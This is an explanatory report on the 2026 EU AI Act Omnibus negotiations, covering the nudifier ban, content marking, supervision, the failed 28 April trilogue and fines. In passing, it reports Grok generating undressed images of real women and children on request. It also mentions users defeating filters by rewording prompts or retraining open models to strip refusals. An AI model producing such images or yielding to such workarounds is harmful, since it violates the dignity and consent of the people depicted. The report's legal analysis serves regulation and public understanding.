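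Merz's speech three days earlier had evidently not won over enough of the other governments. Parliament was also unlikely to accept the smaller package. Table.Media reported on 16 April that Parliament's negotiators had found an earlier version of the Council's offer insufficient and had set out their own arguments in an unofficial paper. In Strasbourg on 28 April, Cyprus was able to discuss definitions and guidelines, while Kokalari and McNamara had a mandate to move twelve laws.

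## What else in the package was still disputed?

AI in products was one of five subjects left for the political negotiators on 28 April. The Council of the European Union's note of 17 April lists the other four: the ban on "nudifier" systems, the supervisory powers of the Commission's AI Office, the date by which existing systems must mark AI-generated content, and the date by which each member state must have a regulatory sandbox.

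Officials had by then provisionally settled the rules on registration, staff training and the use of sensitive data to find bias. Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus*, which drew on a negotiating document of 15 April, described the agreed points as mainly technical details. The 17 April version went beyond technical details, because it settled whether companies have a legal duty to train their staff in AI.

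| Issue | Commission proposal | Council mandate | Parliament mandate | On the eve of 28 April | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudifiers | No ban | Ban, also covering child sexual abuse material, from 2 February 2027 | Ban on sexual images and videos of real people | Agreed in principle, wording open | Ban on both, from 2 December 2026 |
| Marking by systems already on the market | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 November 2026 | Open | By 2 December 2026 |
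| Registering systems that providers consider not high-risk | Abolish | Keep, with a shorter form | Keep, with a shorter form | Provisionally agreed | Keep, with a shorter form |
| Staff AI literacy | Authorities encourage it | Authorities encourage it | Companies must support it | Provisionally agreed | Companies must support it |
| Sensitive data for finding bias | All AI, where "necessary" | All AI, where "strictly necessary" | "Strictly necessary" for providers of high-risk AI, "necessary" for others | Provisionally agreed | All AI, where "strictly necessary" |
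| AI Office's power over certain systems | Exclusive | Exclusive, with more exceptions | Not exclusive | Open | Exclusive, but national authorities can ask it to act |
| National sandboxes | No delay beyond 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2027 | Earlier than the Council's date | Open | By 2 August 2027 |

### Where the nudifier ban came from

The Commission's bill of November 2025 contained no such ban. Around the turn of the year, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and in some cases children in ordinary photos. The law firm Linklaters, in *Omnibus Agreement* (2026), attributes the ban to public outrage over such tools.

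Spain proposed the ban in the Council of the European Union. In comments from late February collected by the Council, other governments were sympathetic but cautious. Ireland supported a ban but wanted careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Slovenia warned against duplicating EU laws that already dealt with such material, and Belgium did not want the ban to delay the rest of the Omnibus.

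By the end of March both mandates included a ban. Linklaters wrongly dates it to the trilogues, and A&O Shearman wrongly lists it among the provisions that were in neither mandate beforehand. Parliament's version covered only realistic images and videos, while the Council's also covered audio and had a separate ban on child sexual abuse material. Parliament's text set no separate starting date for the ban, so it would presumably have applied as soon as the Omnibus entered into force.

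Both versions had to address general chatbots such as Grok, which had undressed people in images on request. A ban on apps sold for that purpose would have missed them. But a ban on every system capable of producing a nude image of a real person, which was the Council's starting point, could catch almost any good image generator. The Council therefore counted a system as capable only if such material was its purpose, or a foreseeable result that its safeguards did not reliably prevent. Parliament exempted companies with effective safety measures.

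By 17 April the negotiators had agreed to cover both kinds of material and to draft the ban narrowly. They had also dropped the word "capable". According to the recitals of the final law, providers may still develop the technical ability to generate such images.

### Which images count

Article 5(1)(ba) of the European Union's final text covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or shows that person engaged in sexually explicit activities. The article does not define intimate parts, so the list in the recitals matters. The negotiators changed that list after 17 April.

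| Draft of 17 April | Final recital |
|---|---|
| "Namely" the parts listed, so the list is complete | "Notably" the parts listed, so others may count |
| Genitals, pubic area, anus | The same |
| Fully exposed buttocks | Exposed buttocks |
| Female nipple or areola | Exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae |

Under the draft, a company could have argued that a fake topless picture was legal if a hand or a strip of tape hid the nipples. The final wording makes that argument much weaker.

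A fake picture of a colleague in a bikini is still outside the ban, because the recitals exclude partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts and shows no sexual activity. Many of the pictures users generated with Grok showed women in bikinis or underwear, so the ban would not have covered a good part of the scandal that led to it. Victims may still have remedies under national law, for instance under the right to one's own image.

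"Realistic" describes how the person is depicted, not the scene. A believable nude of a politician on the moon counts, even if the body looks nothing like the politician's real one, but a cartoon does not. The Council's mandate had expressly protected satire that does not depict people realistically. The final law no longer mentions satire, but this probably changes little because the ban does not cover unrealistic caricatures anyway.

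Editing a picture that is already intimate is prohibited only if the edit exposes more of the body, for example by removing remaining clothes, or changes the sexual activity shown. Brightening the picture is therefore allowed.

Article 5(1)(bb) bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. The ban applies regardless of consent. There is an exception for people with a lawful reason under national law, such as police investigating a crime. The final recitals also mention red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce output it shouldn't. The April draft did not mention it, and without such an exception a company could have broken the law by checking whether its filters worked.

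### How a company can show consent

Parliament's version referred only to the person's consent. The final law follows the Council and requires consent that is freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. The consent must also cover the particular image or alteration, so someone who posed nude for a photographer has not thereby consented to an AI video made from the photos.

Proving consent is harder than defining it. The person who uploads a photo is often not the person in it, and a ticked box saying "I have permission" is poor evidence. According to the recitals, a company whose system is meant to produce intimate images needs a reliable, GDPR-compliant way to collect and prove the depicted person's consent.

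The April draft gave account authentication and controlled picture uploads as an example. The final law gives no example, so companies have to work out their own method. They could compare each uploaded photo with a live picture of the account holder, but that would involve processing biometric data, which the GDPR restricts.

Under the recitals, doctors may use AI that depicts intimate parts, for example in anatomical simulations, if the patient consents. In an emergency, they may do so even if the patient cannot consent.

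### An app built to undress people

An app that removes the clothes from people in photos is intended to produce intimate images, so a company may not put it on the EU market unless it can show that the people depicted have consented. Good filters against other kinds of abuse do not change this, and neither does a clause in the terms of service that forbids customers to upload photos of other people if the advertising invites them to do so.

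The company might relabel the app as a tool for trying on swimwear and claim that nude images are not its purpose. The question would then be whether such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". They plainly are if any customer can get one by choosing "no swimwear". The company would need safeguards that reliably prevent this, which an app offering that option does not have.

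The ban also applies to use, but only by a "deployer" who intends to make such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A pupil who uses the app to make a fake nude image of a classmate therefore does not break the AI Act, although the pupil may well commit a crime under national law. In practice, the ban mostly targets the companies that supply the tools.

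In April the negotiators were still considering a clause that would have exempted conduct already covered by two EU criminal law directives from the ban on use. This would have addressed Slovenia's worry about duplication. The final law lets both sets of rules apply, but restates that member states may not punish anyone twice for the same conduct.

### A general image model with filters

A company that offers a general image generator has a different problem. It does not want nude images of real people, but its model has learned what bodies look like and can edit photos. The law prohibits the company from offering the model only if all of the following are true:

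- The model's design or features make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result.
- A user can get them without "significant technical modification".
- The company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that it observes or hears about.

In April, the draft still offered a choice between "effective" and "adequate" safeguards. Both mandates had used "effective", which could suggest that a filter has to work, while "adequate" puts more weight on the effort. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The recitals mention cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and checking pictures before the user sees them.

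Here is how the test might work in four situations, assuming that the user is acting professionally.

| Situation | The company | The user |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filters fail once after an elaborate trick, and the company closes the gap | Probably complies | Breaks the ban |
| A simple rewording gets past the filters, users report it, and the company does nothing | Probably breaks the ban | Breaks the ban |
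| A request for an ordinary beach photo produces a nude by accident | Depends on how likely this was and on the safeguards | Complies |
| Someone downloads an open model and retrains it to remove its refusals | Probably complies, if retraining is a "significant" modification | Breaks the ban by making the images |

Open models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to judge. A company can watch for abuse and block accounts on its own website, but it cannot repair copies that other people have downloaded. The recitals allow for this by requiring a company to correct misuse only as far as is reasonable for the way it releases its system. Retraining a model is surely a technical modification, but deleting the one line of code that calls a safety filter may not be a *significant* one. If it isn't, a company that relies only on such a filter has not done enough.

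The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, so authorities and courts still have to decide how good a filter must be. Companies that breach Article 5 face the Act's largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output, for example with an invisible watermark in a picture, so that software can recognise it as artificial. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The negotiators disagreed only about how much longer to give systems already on the market by then.

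The Commission and the Council wanted to give AI systems already on the market six extra months to add the required marks, and Parliament wanted three. They settled on four. Systems that reach the market on or after 2 August get no extra time, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). An image generator launched in June 2026 has until 2 December to add its marks, while one launched in September needs them from the first day.

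There was a practical case for some delay. In May the Commission was still drafting a code of practice on labelling synthetic content. Linklaters expected the code by June, which would have left companies perhaps two months to adapt existing products to it. In a statement published by the Council of the European Union in June, Belgium accepted that there were technical difficulties but regretted the postponement because of the risk from deepfakes. The extra time does not affect the separate duty to tell people that a video is a deepfake.

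### What officials had already settled

Parliament and the Council had both rejected the Commission's proposal to end a registration requirement. Under the 2024 Act, a provider that decides its system is not high-risk, even though it belongs to an area listed in Annex III, must enter the system in a public EU database. A provider might decide this, for example, about software that only converts CVs into a standard format. The Commission wanted such providers to keep their reasoning on file instead and show it to authorities on request. Parliament and the Council kept the database entry but removed two items from the form: the countries where the system is available, and a short summary of why the provider considers it not high-risk.

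Removing the countries does little harm. The summary was more useful, because a journalist or a rejected applicant could have used it to challenge the provider's judgement. The public can still see that the system exists and which legal exception the provider relies on, but only the authorities can demand the full assessment.

Parliament got most of what it wanted on AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. The 2024 Act required companies to ensure a "sufficient level" of it. The Commission and the Council wanted to replace this duty with encouragement from public authorities, although Estonia had argued that the authorities should help companies meet the duty rather than take it over. Under the final Article 4, companies must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A recruitment firm could probably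 comply by giving its recruiters a short course on the typical errors of their CV-sorting program. Keeping a duty on companies must therefore reduce the saving that the Commission had expected from ending compulsory training.

A company that wants to check whether its CV-sorting program rejects too many applicants of a certain ethnic origin may need to know the applicants' ethnic origin, which the GDPR normally protects as sensitive data. The 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data where "strictly necessary". The Commission wanted to weaken this to "necessary" and extend the permission to all AI systems and models, and to the businesses that use them.

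As the Covington lawyers at Inside Privacy point out, Parliament and the Council accepted the wider group but restored the strict test, in line with the data protection authorities' concerns. For AI that is not high-risk, the Council's wording prevailed, which was stricter than Parliament's "necessary". The company must first check whether synthetic or anonymised data would do. It may not pass the sensitive data on to others, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Belgium complained that the law still does not make clear what "strictly necessary" means.

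The Commission had also proposed moving this permission from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, and the negotiators kept the move. The Omnibus postpones Article 10 along with the other high-risk requirements, so the permission would have been delayed too if it had stayed there. Under Article 4a it already applies, so companies can look for bias before the high-risk rules start.

### Who supervises the largest AI companies

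The Commission wanted its AI Office to be the only supervisor of AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities would normally still supervise a recruitment program that another company builds on OpenAI's model.

The Council kept the AI Office's exclusive power but added exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the third compromise text* (2026) lists law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions among the areas that stay with national authorities. Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to step in whenever the AI Office took no action. The presidency warned that this would need further work on how the EU and national levels fitted together, but asked the ambassadors whether they could accept it.

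The outcome affects who can enforce the nudifier ban. xAI makes both Grok and the model behind it, and Grok is part of X, a very large online platform. If Grok produced banned images again, only the AI Office could act against xAI under the AI Act. An Irish authority, for example, could send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which would have four months to say whether it would use its powers and, if not, why. Under Parliament's approach, the Irish authority could have started its own case if the AI Office did nothing.

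A single supervisor prevents 27 authorities from judging the same chatbot differently, but one understaffed office can then delay every case. The final law gives the AI Office strong powers, including inspections and daily penalties for companies that refuse to cooperate. It also requires the EU to give the office adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the normal budget procedure.

### Could any of these have blocked a deal?

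Registration, literacy and sensitive data are very unlikely to have caused the talks to fail, because officials had settled them eleven days before the session. Compromise was easy on the deadlines for marking and sandboxes, and in May the negotiators chose dates between the two positions. The AI Office's powers raised a question of principle, but Parliament agreed that the office should supervise these systems. It wanted a safeguard in case the office failed to act, and a right to request action partly met that demand.

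The nudifier ban is the only other part of the package that was plausibly still in dispute. On 29 April Table.Media reported that the details of the ban were one of the main points of contention, along with industrial AI. Oliver Belitz's article for Conventus Law identifies AI in products as the unresolved question and reports that several other issues had moved closer to consensus. These accounts can both be right if the negotiators had agreed on a ban but not on its wording. The later changes to the list of body parts, the standard for safeguards and the starting date suggest that the wording was still unsettled.

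Such details matter to companies that risk large fines, and they may well have taken up part of the twelve hours, but it is much harder to believe that they alone could have blocked the Omnibus. Both sides wanted the ban, and losing it over the definition of exposed buttocks would have been hard to justify to the public. If anything, the ban was a reason to reach a deal, and Belgium later called it a precondition for supporting the law. In the negotiating table of 17 April, officials had marked the lines on nudifiers yellow, meaning that the wording still needed adjusting, and the deletion of Section A red.

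## How did the session of 28 April end without a deal?

Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, went into the session with permission to offer Parliament almost anything on AI in products except what Parliament had asked for, which was to move twelve laws to Section B. On 22 April nearly all the ambassadors had opposed moving even some of them, according to the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026). This note of 30 April, addressed to the same ambassadors, is also the most detailed account of the session. It needs some caution because it gives the view of the presidency, which had just failed to reach a deal. The official minutes of 22 April, in the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026), confirm only that the ambassadors prepared the trilogue.

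### From 1 p.m. to 2 a.m.

The three institutions had set out their priorities at the first political trilogue, on 26 March, and told their officials to start work on the text. The second trilogue was supposed to conclude the negotiations. Parliament's legislative tracker listed no further session before formal adoption, according to *EU lawmakers fail to agree on watered-down AI Act* (2026), a Computerworld article republished by longform.social.

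The talks began at 1 p.m. Strasbourg time (11:00 GMT). Luca Bertuzzi of the news service MLex, quoted by IAPP, wrote that they broke down around 2 a.m., and *AI Omnibus* (2026), by Isabelle Szczepanski of the French site Électron Libre, gives the same time. The talks therefore lasted about thirteen hours, and the "twelve hours" in most reports is probably a round figure. heise online and Casovan place the talks in Brussels, but the Council of the European Union had scheduled them for Strasbourg, where Kokalari and McNamara also planned to brief journalists the next day.

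That briefing was cancelled at the last moment, and neither co-rapporteur's office immediately answered Computerworld's questions. On the Council's side, Foo reports that an unnamed Cypriot official said it had not been possible to reach an agreement with Parliament.

Foo's unnamed sources expected another round of talks in about two weeks, while Politico, citing diplomats and EU officials, reported that the institutions had postponed the talks indefinitely. By 30 April, the next round was scheduled for 6 May.

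### What Cyprus offered

The presidency's paper of 17 April contained a basic package and three sets of possible additions, options B to D. According to the note of 30 April, Cyprus offered Parliament the basic package with the additions from options B and C.

| Concession | In the paper of 17 April | Offered on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission may limit AI Act requirements where a product law protects people equally well | Basic package | Yes |
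| Guidelines on combining the procedures, by 1 August 2027 | Basic package | Yes |
| No need to examine risks that the AI obviously does not pose | Basic package | Yes |
| Manufacturers keep their choice of assessment procedure | Basic package | Yes |
| Narrower definition of "safety component" | Basic package | Yes, with extra clarifications |
| "Bridge" standards for products under both laws | Option B | Yes |
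| AI is not high-risk if the product needs an outside check only for reasons such as radio interference | Option C | Yes |
| Moving some laws, for example the one on machinery, to Section B | Option D | No |

According to the note, this package was "very generous" and met all of Parliament's concerns. It would have changed little for the factory robot, because the camera that stops the arm would still have been high-risk. Software that only plans the arm's movements to save electricity would not have been high-risk if a fault in it could not hurt anyone.

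The first concession in the table came closest to what Parliament wanted, because it could have exempted manufacturers from some AI Act requirements. But the draft left the Commission to decide which requirements to limit and set no deadline for that decision. It also covered only Articles 9 to 15, which left out quality management (Article 17), one of the areas where the two sets of rules overlap most for the manufacturer of a tumour-detection program.

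Cyprus evidently saw these gaps too. On 30 April it asked the ambassadors whether they would accept a deadline of 2 August 2027 for the Commission and the addition of Article 17. Neither change required moving any of the twelve laws out of Section A, so the Council could probably have offered more on 28 April without moving them.

According to the note, Parliament seemed for "a brief moment" to be "on the verge of accepting" the package, but its team then told the Council that the package was not sufficient. Only the Council's side has given this account.

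Parliament's offer in return is much less clear. The Council's paper of 17 April refers to Parliament's proposal to move *all* the laws, and the note of 30 April to its demand to move "all or some". Oliver Belitz, writing for Conventus Law, also says Parliament wanted to move some or all of the products. Perhaps Kokalari and McNamara had indicated during the night that they would accept moving fewer than twelve laws. But the phrase "all or some" may also just reflect option D, which the ambassadors had already discussed.

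By 30 April the negotiators had a preliminary agreement on the text of the ban on nudifiers. The note lists a single open question, the definition of intimate parts, in which the words "fully exposed" were still in square brackets before both "buttocks" and "female breasts". The ban was therefore no longer a serious obstacle. Cyprus did not ask the ambassadors for any further room to negotiate on the AI Office, the marking of AI-generated content or the sandboxes.

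### Reports that confuse the positions

Parliament's mandate contained the exemption, and the Council resisted it. A web page titled *EU AI Omnibus Trilogue Fails on April 28, 2026* wrongly describes Parliament as demanding full compliance with the AI Act, alongside civil society groups, while industry wanted relief. The mistake is easy to make, because many of the loudest opponents of the exemption, such as van Sparrentak, are members of Parliament who were arguing against their own institution's position.

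Casovan describes the two sides correctly but links the Council's resistance to sensitive areas such as financial supervision, law enforcement and border management. Those areas belong to the separate dispute about the AI Office, and none of the twelve product laws deals with them.

### Who stopped the talks?

The Council's note states that Parliament proposed to postpone the negotiations and hold another trilogue. The Greens/EFA press release of 29 April instead claims that Commissioner Virkkunen proposed a two-week pause after "the EPP rapporteur" (Kokalari) had been delaying for hours.

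Both accounts may be true. The co-rapporteurs work alongside negotiators from each of the other political groups and need to know that enough groups will support the result. According to the Greens, the EPP and Virkkunen found a majority in Parliament for stopping. So Virkkunen may have suggested the pause, and Parliament's team may then have put it to the Council as its own request. The Greens had two negotiators on the bill, so they were in a position to know, but they were also angry with Virkkunen and the EPP.

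The third trilogue came eight days after the session. A two-week pause would have been risky because it would have ended on about 12 May, roughly when time was running out to replace the old dates.

### Why the agreed dates could not be saved

No part of a trilogue deal is final until negotiators agree on all of it. A dispute about AI in lifts and toys, which did not have to comply until August 2027, therefore held up relief for providers of recruitment software, who had to comply in August 2026.

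That rule is a negotiating custom, and Parliament and the Council could have set it aside. They could have cut the disputed amendments and adopted the rest of the bill. They could also have passed a short law containing only the dates, or an even narrower one postponing only the urgent rules, those for Annex III systems.

The EU had handled dates and content separately a year earlier, when it changed its rules on companies' sustainability reporting. It first passed a short "stop-the-clock" directive that only moved the dates. That took about seven weeks from proposal to publication, and the EU then spent months negotiating the content. The Commission could have divided the AI omnibus the same way in November 2025, but it put the dates and the other amendments into one bill.

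There is little sign that anyone in the spring of 2026 formally proposed splitting the dates from the rest of the bill. Denmark and Finland came closest by asking for a narrow bill in the February comments collected by the Council of the European Union, but neither asked for a separate law. The options that Cyprus sent to the ambassadors two days after the failed session all concerned the terms for AI in products, and none separated the dates from the rest.

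A split would have suited the Council, which wanted the new dates and did not want to move any laws. It would have been bad for the EPP, because once the recruitment companies had their extra time, most of the pressure on the Council to concede anything on machinery or medical devices would have gone. Parliament also had to approve any short law, so members who wanted the exemption had good reason to reject one.

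### Was the Council too rigid?

Kokalari blamed the Council. She said in a press statement that Parliament had voted for a strong mandate and needed more time, and that the Council "needs to show that they are serious about cutting bureaucracy". Table.Media reported that Parliament criticised the Council's unwillingness to compromise.

Six days before the session, the ambassadors ruled out moving any law, even though the presidency had suggested transferring machinery as a possible concession. The Council accepted that transfer on 7 May, so it could probably have accepted it on 28 April.

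The Council improved its offer during the session, and Parliament's demand was very large. Kokalari wanted to change the status of twelve laws, and for most of the products those laws covered, the case that the AI Act duplicated existing rules was weak. Refusing to accept part of the change did not make a government rigid if it considered the change harmful.

### Did the EPP and the far right block a deal?

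Van Sparrentak called the outcome a "German EPP coup together with the far right at the highest level". In their release, the Greens claimed that the EPP was acting on orders but gave no evidence for this.

The part about the far right is plausible because the EPP does not have a majority even with all of Renew and the European Conservatives and Reformers. If the Social Democrats and the Greens wanted to accept the Council's package, the EPP needed support from parties further to the right to refuse it. Casovan also mentions speculation about an "alternative majority" that might pass the changes.

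This would also explain the "brief moment" in the Council's note. The Greens' other negotiator, Markéta Gregorová, said that her group had shown openness, "as the Council did". Perhaps the groups that disliked the exemption were ready to accept the offer, but the EPP then found enough votes to stop them. But Gregorová also blamed part of Renew, so the members who held out were not only on the right.

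The full Parliament had adopted a mandate containing the exemption, and Kokalari was defending it. Whatever the motives behind that vote, the EPP was following the mandate, so "coup" is still the wrong word. It was the Greens who wanted Parliament's team to give up part of its official position that night. They were entitled to want that, since negotiators are expected to compromise on mandates.

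### Did Germany cause the failure?

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in the European Parliament, accused Merz of holding the EU's legislative process hostage. He also accused Merz's CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, of preventing the ban on nudifier apps, according to heise online.

Merz had applied pressure with his speech in Hanover. After the deal in May, Agence Europe described the transfer of machinery as a key German demand that had become one of the main sticking points. Euronews' *AI Omnibus agreements* (2026) reports that some governments also complained that Germany had not cooperated in time, but it does not name those governments or explain what Germany should have done earlier.

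But the German government was divided. On 27 April, the Social Democrats in the German parliament, who govern in coalition with Merz, sent their colleagues in the European Parliament a letter headed "VERY URGENT!". They asked their colleagues to oppose any weakening of the Act's common rules for all sectors, and warned that the change would help foreign companies more than European ones. Maximilian Henning of Euractiv revealed the letter, and the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* summarises it.

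Germany also had little power to block a deal in the Council, where almost every other government opposed the transfer. If German pressure decided the outcome, it must have worked through the EPP members in Parliament. Kokalari, who is Swedish, later denied that machinery was a concession to Germany alone and cited complaints from many European companies. Foo's unnamed sources likewise say "some countries" insisted on an exemption. Lagodinsky is probably right that Merz made it harder for the EPP to give way, but Parliament had adopted the demand before Merz's speech.

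### Did someone use the deadline on purpose?

The EPP may also have let the session fail because it expected a better offer closer to August. The Council's position would be weakest near the deadline, since governments did not want to be responsible for applying rules without standards. On 28 April there was still time for one more attempt, so refusing the offer was not yet very risky.

This explanation fits what happened two days after the session, when Cyprus again asked the ambassadors about moving the law on machinery, which they had just refused to do. It also fits the Greens' claim that Kokalari delayed for hours.

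None of this proves a plan to stall, because a negotiator who thought the offer was too small would have behaved in much the same way. Parliament also wanted the postponement, so the deadline put pressure on the EPP too, and in May Parliament dropped its demand to move eleven of the twelve laws.

The best-supported explanation is that Parliament had told its negotiators to move twelve laws and the ambassadors had told Cyprus not to move any. Cyprus tried to satisfy Parliament by other means and came fairly close. Merz's campaign and the majority to the right of the centre help explain why Parliament did not accept what it offered. The approaching deadline explains why both sides were more flexible a week later.

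### Immediate reactions

Two industry associations took opposite views of the failure. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DIGITALEUROPE told IAPP that "the democratic process is working as it should" and welcomed another chance to get the Act right. She repeated a figure of €31 billion in unnecessary costs, which seems to be an old estimate for the whole Act. Ben Brake, director of DOT Europe, which represents online platforms, called the breakdown a setback for the digital economy and urged the negotiators to resume talks quickly.

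The difference makes sense because DIGITALEUROPE had campaigned for the exemption, which was still possible after the talks failed, while online platforms had little to gain from new rules for lifts and machinery but could benefit from the postponement and other parts of the bill. Brake's reaction also casts doubt on van Sparrentak's remark that Big Tech was "probably popping champagne". CCIA Europe, the large technology companies' association, had proposed the new dates that were now at risk.

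AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions, thought the institutions were rushing the Omnibus through without properly considering fundamental rights, and that more time could improve the text. But it also feared that the delay might lead to no protection against sexualised deepfakes at all. It argued that the ban should not fail over technical definitions of intimate body parts, because the important question is whether the person depicted has explicitly consented.

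Laura Caroli could not see "anything positive" in the outcome. She feared it would sink the Omnibus and undermine European work on standards, but she still saw a small window to fix things. *AI Act amendments show limits of EU digital simplification agenda* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the failure as perhaps the first practical setback for the Commission's wider drive to simplify digital law.

The Commission wanted a quick agreement, but not if speed made the text worse. On 5 May, the day before the next trilogue, Virkkunen said she was "very confident" that the negotiators would find a solution, according to Agence Europe.

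## What would have applied on 2 August 2026 without a deal?

A proposal to amend an EU regulation has no legal effect until Parliament and the Council adopt it, it is published in the Official Journal and it enters into force. Neither Virkkunen's confidence nor the two institutions' agreement on new dates therefore changed the law. Until an amendment took effect, companies had to go by Article 113 of the AI Act as enacted, which Springlex reproduces. Under its general rule ("It shall apply from 2 August 2026"), the duties for Annex III systems would start on that day without any further decision.

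On 28 April, the European Commission still gave 2 August 2026 as the deadline in its online answers about the Act, and said enforcement would start the same day. It also explained the proposed delay on that page, so a reader skimming it could easily have mistaken the deadline.

### What was due to start

From 2 August, the provider of a CV-sorting program would have had to meet requirements on risk management, training data and human oversight, among other things. After the conformity assessment, it would also have had to sign an EU declaration of conformity, put the CE marking on the program or its documentation, register the program, and keep the paperwork for ten years.

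The employer that uses the program is a "deployer" and has duties of its own. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy of the provision, the employer must:

- follow the provider's instructions and have competent people oversee the program;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- keep the automatic logs for at least six months;
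- tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, and tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work;
- stop using the program and alert the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the program poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

An employer cannot do all of this alone. If the provider had not written proper instructions by August, the employer would have had none to follow.

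Other rules were due to apply on the same day, and the Omnibus would have postponed only some of them. The last column uses the dates the negotiators later agreed.

| Rule | Without a deal | With the Omnibus in force in time |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
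| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| The same marks, systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Commission fines for providers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Under Article 113, the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until a year after the providers' duties began. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

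For many well-known AI companies, the marking rule was probably the most urgent, and Casovan advised companies to have their marking technology ready.

Companies that welcomed the delay still had work to finish by August. Banks, for instance, had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot, as Clancy pointed out in June in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026). According to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, the Commission published guidelines and a voluntary code of practice to help with the transparency rules, and its AI Office set up tools for reporting suspected breaches.

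### The fines

Article 99, in AGORA's copy of the 2024 Act, sets three maximum fines for companies.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Duties of providers, deployers, importers and distributors, and the transparency rules | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

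The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for most companies, but the lower one for small and medium-sized companies. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million that sold a CV-sorting program without meeting the requirements could be fined up to €120,000. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for the same violation.

A company with 500 employees and a turnover of €100 million had more to lose if the Omnibus failed. It is too big to count as medium-sized, so its maximum fine under the 2024 Act was €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover. The Omnibus extended the "whichever is lower" rule to companies of this size for everything except banned practices, which cut the maximum to €3 million.

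These are maximum fines, and an authority has to consider the circumstances, including how many people the breach affected, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, and whether it cooperated. A company that had seriously tried to comply despite the lack of standards could expect a much smaller fine than one that had ignored the Act.

### The CV-sorting program of June and the one of September

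Many systems would have been exempt from the high-risk rules even if the original date had held. Article 111(2) of the 2024 Act exempted systems already on the market or in service before 2 August 2026, unless their design later changed significantly. The bans in Article 5 apply regardless of a system's age.

Suppose two companies sell nearly identical CV-sorting programs to private employers, one starting in June 2026 and the other in September. Without a deal, the second company would have had to meet every requirement before its first sale, while the first could have kept selling its program without meeting them. This exemption, in Article 111(2), also covers customers because it applies to "operators", a term that includes deployers. Article 26 would therefore not have required an employer using the June program to tell applicants about it, although the GDPR might still have required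 something similar.

| What happens to the program | Would the high-risk rules have applied? |
|---|---|
| First sold in June 2026 and never changed significantly | No |
| First sold in June; the provider fixes a display error in November | No |
| First sold in June; in November the provider redesigns it to score recorded interviews as well | Almost certainly, from the redesign |
| Finished in June but first supplied to a customer in September | Yes |
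| First sold in June; a new customer buys the same version in October | Unclear under the 2024 Act |

The last case matters most for sales. EU product law usually looks at when each individual product reaches the market, so the copy sold in October would have counted as new. The EU's amending regulation, the Omnibus, later settled the question in the industry's favour by making the first unit of a "type and model" decisive. If the Omnibus had failed, that clarification would have been lost.

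It is also unclear what counts as a significant change. A recital of the 2024 Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, treats the term as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". That is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. But the June program never had a conformity assessment, so the provider could not have planned for changes in one. The program also did not have to comply with the requirements, so it is odd to ask whether a change affects its compliance. A provider that retrains its program every month on new applications would have had to guess how much retraining counted as a significant change.

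The recital also mentions changes in a system's intended purpose, while the article refers only to changes in its design. If the provider started advertising the unchanged program for choosing whom to promote, the recital would support applying the rules, but a court might follow the article's narrower wording.

### What companies had reason to do

Article 111(2) gave companies a reason to sell a first copy before August, even if the program would have benefited from a few more months of testing. Selling early was an attractive precaution because nobody knew whether the Omnibus would pass. A company that did so lost nothing if it passed, and had at least a good argument that its program was exempt if it failed.

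After 2 August, the provider would have had a reason to leave the design alone. Suppose it discovered that the June program gave lower scores to applicants with gaps in their employment, many of them mothers. A small correction might not have brought the program under the full set of rules, but a thorough redesign could have, making the better repair more expensive.

This strategy had commercial limits. Large employers might have refused to buy a program that did not meet the new requirements, and AI products change so quickly that few providers could have frozen a design for years.

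The 2024 Act already contained a permanent gap for systems sold before its deadline, and the delay made that gap larger. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act News*, however, reports that critics warned the proposed delay would create a permanent gap for systems sold before the new deadline.

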